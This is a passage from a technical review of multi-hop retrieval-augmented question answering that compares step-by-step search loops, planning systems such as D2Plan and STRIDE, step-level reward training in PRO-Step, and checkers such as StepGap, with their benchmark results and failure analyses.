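The loop also does not seem to help by giving the model less to read. Few of the perfect-evidence prompts contained more than 1,200 tokens of passages, while a single search in the loop returns ten passages, which can total 2,200 words. Astaraki and colleagues found that the loop did not mainly rescue questions with long evidence. The rescued questions had about as much evidence as the ones that models had already answered correctly, and accuracy fell only slightly as the evidence grew longer.

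However, the comparison puts the loop at a disadvantage because it had to find its own passages and sometimes missed one. Staging the evidence may therefore add more than 4 points when the search succeeds. An experiment that supplied the correct passages one hop at a time would measure this directly.

A step-by-step system that had to search did at least as well as the same model given flawless evidence all at once. If search mistakes had multiplied from hop to hop, the step-by-step system should have done much worse. The result may depend on search being easy, since the questions describe their bridge entities in detail and the search engine used an embedding model made for chemistry. Astaraki and colleagues limit their conclusions to chemistry because they found no second benchmark that met all their requirements.

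### How far the result applies to parse-once pipelines

None of these conditions is a parse-once pipeline. The plain perfect-evidence condition supplies the passages once but does not require the model to break down the question.

The control comes closer, because its prompt requires an ordered list of sub-questions before any answers. But the model can read all the passages before it writes the list, and it never has to search, so the control removes the risks that Kang and Li blame for the failures of early plans.

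The gap between the control and the loop is therefore only indirect evidence about whether planning early or late works better. It suggests that breaking the question down all at once can work nearly as well as a loop when the model already has the evidence. A direct test would keep the loop's search engine, partial answers and trimmed context, but make the model write every sub-question before the first search.

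### Questions that the loop lost

A net gain in accuracy can hide many losses on individual questions. Mistral Large answered 13.8 percent of the questions correctly only in the loop, having missed them both from memory and with perfect evidence. But its accuracy was just 2.7 points higher in the loop than with perfect evidence, so it must have answered at least 11 percent of all questions, or about 130, correctly with perfect evidence and incorrectly in the loop. GPT-4o and Llama had far larger net gains, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest losses.

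When searching step by step, models also gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7 percent of the questions that they had answered correctly from memory. The figure was 14.1 percent for Mistral Large, 11.7 percent for Llama and 2.7 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Astaraki and colleagues suggest that some models follow any passage in the prompt, even when it conflicts with their own knowledge, and that an irrelevant early passage can lead a model to drop a correct idea. Some of these changes may be random, since a model does not always give the same answer to the same question.

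### What went wrong inside the loop

To find out why the loop failed, Astaraki and colleagues had a language model audit the record of each run against the benchmark's correct chain. They concentrated on questions that the model under test could not answer from memory. Three of the failures they defined are:

- Missed hop: no passage from any search mentions the main entity or relation of one of the hops.
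- Early stop: the model answers with fewer than 80 percent of the hops covered and too little support for its statements.
- Fixation: the searches lock onto a chemically similar but wrong term, such as "benzylic" when the question requires "phenoxyl".

The table shows how often each failure occurred in four of the models and how many points lower accuracy was in runs with the failure than in runs without it.

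| Model | Missed hop | Early stop | Fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.6% (−14.7) | 11.5% (−11.1) | 15.0% (−54.4) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2% (−38.9) | 3.2% (−21.5) | 20.4% (−53.5) |
| GPT-5 | 29.2% (−15.8) | 22.9% (−15.6) | 17.2% (−58.6) |
| Mistral Large | 15.6% (−31.2) | 12.6% (−23.8) | 25.8% (−47.9) |

Multiplying the two figures in a cell gives a rough estimate of the points lost to that failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 loses about 8.2 points to fixation (0.150 × 54.4), compared with 2.0 to missed hops and 1.3 to early stops. Fixation causes the largest loss in all eleven models. These are upper estimates, because harder questions make both the failure and a wrong answer more likely.

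#### Missed hops

Astaraki and colleagues report that missed hops were particularly common at the end of the chain. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell from 77.9 percent when the searches covered every hop to 49.2 percent when they missed at least one. Even with a missed hop, models answered nearly half of the questions correctly, though they had failed on all of them from memory.

For one of these correct answers, the chain ran from coordination polymers through a particular helicene, a spiral-shaped molecule, to metal ions. The searches never found anything about the helicene, so the system had no evidence for the middle of the chain. The model still correctly answered "a coordination polymer", which looks like a success in the scores.

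#### Lost anchors

An anchor is a distinctive name or formula in the model's last partial answer, such as "formic acid". The auditor recorded a lost anchor when the next query contained none of that answer's anchors. This happened most often at the second search, where GPT-4o lost its anchors 47.2 percent of the time, and less often at each later search.

It is unclear whether this is a fault. Astaraki and colleagues define a lost anchor as a sign that the model has forgotten what it found, but they interpret the peak at the second search as self-correction, in which the model abandons a weak first guess. The rate alone doesn't show whether the model forgot or corrected itself. The later decline is also hard to interpret, because only some runs continue to a third or fourth search.

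A fixed plan with placeholders, like ReWOO's, avoids accidental losses but also prevents the model from deliberately dropping a bad answer.

#### Fixation on a similar term

Fixation resembles the mistake of following Deadbeat Darling instead of Kevin Drew. Across all models, accuracy was 84.8 percent without fixation and 30.9 percent with it.

In one case, the question asked which class of ligands (molecules that bind to a metal) works *alongside* a second class, described by a chemical property. The description fits phosphines, and the correct answer is N-heterocyclic carbenes. The first search returned a passage that named both, but the model kept searching for phosphines, filled its context with passages about them and answered "phosphine ligands".

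The first search returned the evidence needed to avoid this mistake. The model seems to have misread "alongside", and each later search made the wrong answer look better supported. A planner could have misread the word too, but it would not have produced new queries from its own mistaken partial answers.

#### Stopping at the wrong time

GPT-5 often stopped after its first search, no matter how many hops the question required. When it did so on questions it had missed with perfect evidence, it was right about 64 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 79 percent of the time under the same conditions, probably because it stopped after one search mainly on questions with one or two hops.

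The instructions were to verify answers even when a model could give them from memory. Of 390 multi-hop questions that GPT-5 could answer from memory, it stopped after one search on 124, without evidence for the full chain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did this. GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral Large often used four or five searches on questions that needed only one or two.

#### Failing to combine what the searches found

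In the most common failure, the retrieved passages contain the right answer, but the model names something else, answers too vaguely or merges two substances. This failure made up 87.3 percent of wrong answers on average, from 71.8 percent for GPT-5 to 95.6 percent for Mistral Large. The figure was 58.6 percent when Astaraki and colleagues excluded runs with a missed hop.

These percentages probably overstate how often models fail to combine evidence. Five searches can return up to 50 passages, and one may contain the right answer's name without stating the fact the question requires, as in the extraction failures on MuSiQue. Trimming may also have removed a useful passage before the model answered.

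Some of the questions are faulty too. One asked which field studies a certain reaction of uranyl, a uranium compound. The expected answer was "uranium chemistry", and the auditor recorded a failure because the model answered "actinide chemistry", the broader field that includes it. For *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a later version of the benchmark paper, Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026) had chemists review 120 questions. The chemists rated 12 poor, mostly because those questions had more than one valid answer. Questions with more hops were more likely to be rated poor.

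If the same share applies to the whole set, about 119 of the 1,186 questions are faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave only about 146 wrong answers in the loop. Models will have given the expected answer to some of the faulty questions, but these questions could still account for a large part of the best systems' remaining errors.

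## Revising the plan and checking each step

Some newer systems write a plan at the start but change it when a search fails, and others check each step as they go. Both kinds can repair only the errors they detect, which depend on what each system treats as a failure.

### Rewriting the rest of the plan after a failed search

Luo, Wu and Feng (2026), in *D2PLAN*, trained two small models to work together. The Reasoner writes the plan, the queries and the answers. The Purifier reads the retrieved passages, judges whether they help with the current sub-question and passes on the relevant facts. On a multi-hop question, D²Plan works as follows:

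1. The Reasoner writes an ordered list of sub-questions, with placeholders for answers it doesn't have yet.
2. It searches for an answer to the current sub-question. If the Purifier finds nothing relevant, the Reasoner rewords the query and tries again, up to a fixed limit (three searches in training).
3. After a successful search, it answers the sub-question and rewrites the next one to include what it has learned.
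4. If every search fails, it rewrites the current sub-question and all the remaining ones.
5. When no sub-questions are left, it answers the original question.

Step 3 protects against drift. For example, one question asks on which present-day US holiday the discoverer of an element was born. The element is abundant in a mine in Madagascar and was first discovered in 1791. Search-R1 found that William Gregor discovered titanium, but then searched for "person born on Thanksgiving" and answered Thanksgiving. D²Plan already had a sub-question about the discoverer's birthday. It added Gregor's name to that sub-question, found 25 December and answered Christmas.

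Step 4 can repair a bad plan. Another question asks which chemical element is a homonym of a synonym of a tool used in dog walking. D²Plan first searched for the tool, but the results were about "dogs" in engineering, such as bench dogs in woodworking. The Reasoner made the error worse by searching for engineering tools named "dog". After that search failed, it merged the first two sub-questions into one about a synonym of a dog-walking tool. Its next query included the word "leash", and the results gave the synonym "lead". The word "leash" seems to have come from the model's memory, so the new plan was only part of the repair.

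D²Plan revises its plan only when the Purifier finds nothing relevant. If the Purifier accepted a passage about Deadbeat Darling as the answer to who performed *Darlings*, the system would treat the hop as a success and write the wrong name into the next sub-question.

The final answer can also be wrong when the Purifier is right. One question was how far Nashville is from the place where the baseball player Hod Lisenbee died. D²Plan found that he died in Clarksville, but the collection's copy of the Clarksville article was missing the distance. The Purifier correctly reported that two searches had found nothing, but the Reasoner still answered 95 miles instead of the correct 45.

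### What the plan and the revisions each add

Luo and colleagues also trained versions of their 3-billion-parameter system without some of its parts, though every version kept the Purifier. The table gives model-judged accuracy on two familiar benchmarks and on FRAMES, a harder set of 824 questions, some with five or more hops.

| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no plan | 50.0% | 28.1% | 21.8% |
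| Plan without revision | 50.4% | 29.4% | 23.3% |
| Plan with revision | 52.5% | 33.1% | 26.0% |

The first two rows are among the closest comparisons in this literature between a fixed list of sub-questions and a search without one. The planned version scored 0.4 to 1.5 points higher, although only the version without a plan could search again after an irrelevant result. Chance could explain all three gaps. But only the planned version received a reward for writing the right number of sub-questions, and the two versions learned from different worked examples. The planned version also isn't a pure parse-once pipeline, because it wrote each query with the earlier results in its context.

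Letting the system revise its plan adds another 2 to 4 points. Under the earlier break-even rule, a planned system could never succeed more often than its first plan was right, and revision removes that limit. But this version could also repeat a failed search and rewrite the next sub-question after a success, so the gain doesn't come from changing the plan alone.

Much of the gain seems to come from searching more. Before reinforcement learning, the full system averaged 4.45 searches per MuSiQue question, compared with 2.65 for the plan without revision, and found 1.44 of the needed intermediate answers instead of 1.22. The share of searches that returned a needed answer fell slightly, from 59 to 56 percent. After reinforcement learning, the first search following a revision returned a needed answer 47 percent of the time. The system correctly answered 18 percent of the questions on which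 it revised its plan, compared with 33 percent of all MuSiQue questions, partly because it revises mostly on hard questions.

### An abstract plan before a concrete one

A planner can also go wrong by fixing on a name too soon. *STRIDE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who wrote the book that the movie *Lincoln* was based on. A system that fixes on "Lincoln" may search for the president and name one of his biographers. STRIDE first writes a strategy without names (film, then source book, then author), and then writes sub-questions about *Lincoln*.

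A controller called the Supervisor keeps track of which sub-questions the system has answered, which are waiting and which queries have failed. In each round, it finds every sub-question whose required answers are available and chooses an action for each one:

- Retrieve: search for the answer.
- Rewrite: reword a query that produced no useful facts.
- Answer: work out the answer from facts already found, for example by comparing two dates.

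STRIDE can work on sub-questions at the same time if they don't depend on each other. If any remain unanswered after five rounds, a fallback step answers the original question from whatever the system has found. The Supervisor can change a query to recover from a failed search, but it can't change the list of sub-questions. STRIDE therefore has no step for replacing a bad plan, which makes it closer to a parse-once pipeline than D²Plan is.

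The table shows exact match with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 questions per benchmark.

| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STRIDE | 69.2% | 54.9% | 28.8% |
| Without the abstract strategy | 49.5% | 51.0% | 27.2% |
| Without the Supervisor | 44.8% | 52.2% | 18.3% |

Removing the Supervisor hurt performance the most on two of the three benchmarks. But the version without it answered the sub-questions in a fixed order and based each search only on the previous answer. Working out which of two directors was born first requires answers from both branches. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from cutting links between steps that even a simple fixed plan, such as ReWOO's, would keep.

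The abstract strategy helps greatly on 2WikiMultiHopQA and little on MuSiQue. Chen and colleagues credit it with preventing mistakes over ambiguous names, but their error counts only partly support this. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the strategy reduced failures from 347 to 226, yet failures caused by a bad plan fell only from 59 to 43. Most of the improvement came in cases where the judging model had not marked the plan as bad. On MuSiQue, bad plans caused 230 failures without the strategy and 234 with it. They account for more than a third of the failures there, and STRIDE cannot correct them through revision.

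It is also unclear how often rewording a query repairs a failure. Between 30 and 50 percent of questions with a reworded query ended with an F1 above zero, rising to between 48 and 65 percent after fine-tuning. An answer needs to share only one word with the reference answer to score above zero, and some of these questions might have done so without the rewording.

STRIDE used about 7,500 tokens per question. That is 1.4 to 2.1 times as many as GenGround, a simpler step-by-step system, but less than half as many as DualRAG, a more elaborate one. STRIDE beat DualRAG by about six points on MuSiQue and roughly tied with it on HotpotQA.

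### Scoring each search during training

D²Plan and STRIDE respond to searches that find nothing useful. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, tried to reduce bad steps of every kind, including those that happen to lead to a right answer. Their system searches step by step without a written plan. They trained it with a process reward model, which scores each step of a run instead of only the final answer. The training had five stages:

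1. Qwen2.5-7B produced 16 runs for each of 2,000 questions.
2. A larger model, QwQ-32B, labelled about 110,000 steps from these runs as good or bad and gave a reason for each label. Its instructions treated repeating a failed search as bad and trying a meaningfully different search as good.
3. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, the scorer, to produce the same kind of reasons and labels.
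4. For a set of 5,000 questions, they built trees of possible runs, with up to three alternative next steps at each point.
5. They trained the search model to prefer the better alternative in each pair.

The value of a step *s* is:

*V*(*s*) = *Q*(*s*) + 0.3 × *r*(*s*)

*Q* is the average value of the runs that pass through the step, which depends largely on the F1 of their final answers. *r* is 1 if the scorer labels the step good and 0 if bad. Suppose a flawed step has a *Q* of 0.6 because several runs guessed well afterwards, and a sound alternative has a *Q* of 0.4. The flawed step ranks higher on outcomes alone, but including the scorer's label puts the sound step ahead by 0.7 to 0.6. A later filter would probably discard this pair, because it keeps only pairs in which the preferred step also led to a clearly better answer. The scorer would still have stopped the model from learning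 to prefer the flawed step.

In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the correct chain goes from the television network NBC to its rival CBS, and then to a date. ReasonRAG, a search model whose training rewards depend on the final answer, kept searching for information about NBC when it should have moved on to CBS. It ran the same useless search four times and then made up an answer. PRO-Step moved on to CBS and found the date.

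Under the labelling rules, the first NBC search is bad because it targets the wrong network, and the other three are bad because they repeat a failure. A search for CBS at any of those four points would be good and would get an extra 0.3. Kim and colleagues credit the scorer with catching the error in this example. However, the finished search model works without the scorer, so any benefit when it answers questions has to come from what it learned in training.

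Across five benchmarks, average exact match was 34.5 percent with the scorer and 32.7 percent without it. On MuSiQue the scorer made almost no difference (12.5 percent with it and 12.3 percent without). The gain also depends on the weight of 0.3 in the formula. A weight of 0.5 gave 31.4 percent, worse than using no scorer, and a weight of 1 gave 33.4 percent. Since 0.3 was the best of these settings on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain, the 1.8-point figure is probably somewhat too high.

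The scorer had a larger effect on lucky answers, which are correct answers that follow at least one flawed step. They made up 40.3 percent of PRO-Step's correct answers without the scorer and 26.8 percent with it. But QwQ-32B judged these steps by the same rules it had used to label the training data, so some of the improvement may reflect its particular biases.

Kim and colleagues also report that PRO-Step recovers better from failed searches than Search-R1. They scored each system on the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions where its first search missed the right passage and a later one found it. PRO-Step answered 52.8 percent of its questions correctly, and Search-R1 answered 47.4 percent of its own. PRO-Step's lead was larger, 12.1 points, when the first search had succeeded, so its advantage isn't specific to recovery. If the published counts cover the whole test set, Search-R1 found the passage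 more often after a failed first search, about half the time compared with a little over a third for PRO-Step.

#### Training on repaired answers made the model worse

The scorer also writes reasons, which could help a model correct its mistakes. For 1,456 questions that the search model had failed, Kim and colleagues put the scorer's criticism into the prompt, had the original Qwen2.5-7B continue from the last sound step, and added the new runs to the training data.

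During training, the model's accuracy at telling preferred steps from rejected ones rose from 81 to 91 percent, but its average exact match on the benchmarks fell from 34.5 to 23.8 percent. Kim and colleagues found that the regenerated runs were full of comments on the criticism, such as explanations of why the previous step was wrong. The search model learned to write as though it had received feedback, which it doesn't get when answering real questions. The result is evidence against building training data this way, but not against giving feedback during the search itself, which is how ERASER helped the knowledge-base agents.

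### Choosing among several answers

Another way to limit error propagation is to consider several candidate answers at each hop, as PDRR and Panini do. Two older systems, both tested on long-outdated models, choose among the candidates in different ways.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Tree-of-thought Reasoning for Answering Knowledge-intensive Complex Questions*, introduced ProbTree, which breaks a question into a tree of sub-questions before searching. It answers each one from memory and from retrieved passages. If a question has sub-questions below it, ProbTree also produces an answer by combining theirs. It keeps the answer with the highest confidence, which it measures by the average log-probability of the words in the model's explanation:

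confidence = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(word *j* | earlier words)

Scores closer to zero mean more confidence. ProbTree scores a combined answer by averaging the scores for its explanation, the breakdown of the question, and each sub-question's answer. If the explanation and the breakdown both score −0.1, and the two sub-question answers score −0.2 and −0.6, the average is −0.25. ProbTree would then prefer the combined answer to an answer from passages that scores −0.3. A combined answer can therefore win even when it depends on a doubtful sub-question answer, if the other scores are close enough to zero.

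One question asked when the religious order that founded Harvard College arrived in a certain region. A retrieved passage misled the model into naming John Harvard as the founder, but ProbTree chose the model's answer from memory, the Massachusetts General Court, because it had higher confidence. That answer led to the Puritans as the religious order. The model's answer from memory for their arrival in New England was 1620, and its answer from the retrieved passages was 1630. ProbTree chose 1630, which matched the benchmark's answer.

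ProbTree can also recover from a bad plan without changing it, because it returns to the original question at the top of the tree. For example, one question was which Canadian rock band released "Counterparts" and had a drummer in the Modern Drummer Hall of Fame. A sequential version identified Rush, but then generated a sub-question about the drummer and gave Neil Peart as its final answer. ProbTree generated the same unnecessary sub-question, but answered Rush after returning to the original question.

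With GPT-3, ProbTree scored 41.5 F1 on MuSiQue, compared with 39.0 for the sequential version. Choosing among the three kinds of answer at random scored 25.0, so the confidence scores are informative. But Cao and colleagues examined 150 wrong answers and found that misplaced confidence caused 16 percent of those from HotpotQA, 6 percent from MuSiQue and 10 percent from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

ProbTree passes only one answer up from each sub-question. *BeamAggR* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), built with GPT-3.5 Turbo, passes up two. It samples answers using the model's memory, background text the model writes, Wikipedia and a web search, then counts the votes for each answer. An answer with *f* votes gets a weight proportional to *e*^(*f*/3).

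One question asked what Germany's fourth largest city was originally called. Cologne got seven votes and Darmstadt five, the most of any city. Their weights were therefore:

Cologne: *e*^(7/3) / (*e*^(7/3) + *e*^(5/3)) = 0.66, and Darmstadt: 0.34

BeamAggR then looked up the original names of both cities. It multiplied the probability of each name by the weight of its city, which ranked Colonia Claudia Ara Agrippinensium (0.64) above Darmundestat (0.36). Keeping Darmstadt did not change the answer here. Darmstadt also has an older name, so the second hop did not reveal that it was the wrong city, and Cologne's name ranked first because of the votes Cologne received at the first hop.

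The same would happen with Kevin Drew and Deadbeat Darling, since each leads to a city and a bus terminal.

### When a second candidate helps

As an invented example, suppose the right entity ranks first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent, and lower or not at all the remaining 15 percent.

| How the system chooses | Right entity chosen |
|---|---|
| Keeps only the first candidate | 70% |
| Keeps two and always recognises the right one | 85% |
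| Keeps two, recognises the right one 95% of the time if it ranked first and 50% if second | 74% |
| Keeps two, recognises the right one 85% of the time if it ranked first and 50% if second | 67% |

The right entity is among the two candidates in 85 percent of cases, so no method of choosing between them can exceed that accuracy. In the last row, the system corrects a wrong first choice in 7.5 percent of cases but replaces a correct one in 10.5 percent, so it would do better with only one candidate.

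BeamAggR gained little from keeping two candidates instead of one. On MuSiQue, F1 rose from 36.2 to 36.9, while token use rose from 22,522 to 36,336 per question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, F1 rose from 70.1 to 71.6. Panini gained much more from extra candidates. One likely reason for the difference is that BeamAggR had already chosen its first candidate by a vote among many samples from four sources, which left fewer mistakes for the second candidate to correct.

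Extra candidates also multiply the work. A step that depends on two earlier answers has four combinations to try if each answer has two candidates, and nine if each has three.

### When the check is wrong

A check can miss an error or raise a false alarm. Suppose 90 of every 100 steps are right, and retrying flagged steps fixes half of the wrong ones but spoils a tenth of the right ones. A check that flags 80 percent of wrong steps and 10 percent of right ones raises 17 alarms, of which 9 are false. The retries fix 4 steps and spoil about 1, which leaves about 93 right. A weaker check that flags half of the wrong steps and 30 percent of the right ones raises 32 alarms. Those retries fix 2.5 steps and spoil 2.7 on average, which leaves slightly fewer right steps than before.

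Luo and colleagues saw how much the quality of the check matters when they tried different Purifiers on FRAMES, with the same Reasoner:

| Purifier | Accuracy | Searches per question | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 4.89 | 432 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not trained for the task | 26.7% | 5.06 | 359 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained for the task | 29.5% | 4.59 | 381 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B, not trained for the task | 28.9% | 4.89 | 653 s |
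| Qwen-Max, not trained for the task | 32.2% | 4.65 | not reported |

With the untrained small model as the Purifier, the score was half a point lower than with no Purifier, a difference of only about four questions that could be chance. The trained version did better and saved time because the Reasoner had much less text to process, but it needed about 20 percent more graphics memory.

Labels for training a checker can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel 500 of QwQ-32B's steps, and the two models agreed on 80.6 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for steps that contained reasoning alone. The reasoning steps hardly matter, because they make up 0.5 percent of the training labels. Searches make up 71 percent, so the scorer learned mostly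 from labels on which two capable models often disagreed.

People find the task hard too. For Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, two annotators judged whether the evidence supported each of 181 steps from multi-hop searches, and their kappa was 0.70. StepGap is a checker that sorts faulty steps into three kinds, each with its own repair:

- The step contradicts the evidence, so the model should retract it.
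- The evidence is about the wrong thing, so the model should search again.
- The evidence is relevant but doesn't establish the claim, so the model should search for the missing link.

One of its tests checks whether the retrieved page is about the entity the step was meant to find. Such a test might catch the mix-up between Deadbeat Darling and *Darlings*.

Ji and colleagues also show that a useless checker can get an excellent score. Researchers often test only whether a checker flagged any step on a question that the system got wrong. If a share *w* of the answers are wrong, a checker that flags every step has a precision of *w* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2*w*/(1 + *w*). In this test, 84 percent of the answers were wrong, so that checker's F1 would be 0.91.

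Two of the checkers tested flagged about 95 percent of steps and scored 91.4 by this measure. Their step-level F1 was at most 69, not far below StepGap's 72.0, because 59 percent of the steps were faulty. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty steps caught and the share of sound steps passed, was 50 percent, the same as guessing.

Detecting an error doesn't help if the model continues without correcting it, as D²Plan did when it answered 95 miles. Ji and colleagues therefore used StepGap's labels to set rewards during training. The reward fell by 0.15 if the model ignored an alarm and by 0.05 if it responded with nearly the same query as before, as ReasonRAG did with NBC. The reward rose by 0.10 for a new search and by 0.15 for retracting a contradicted claim. With these and related rewards, Qwen2.5-7B's exact match rose from 32.1 to 35.4 percent, averaged over three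 training runs.
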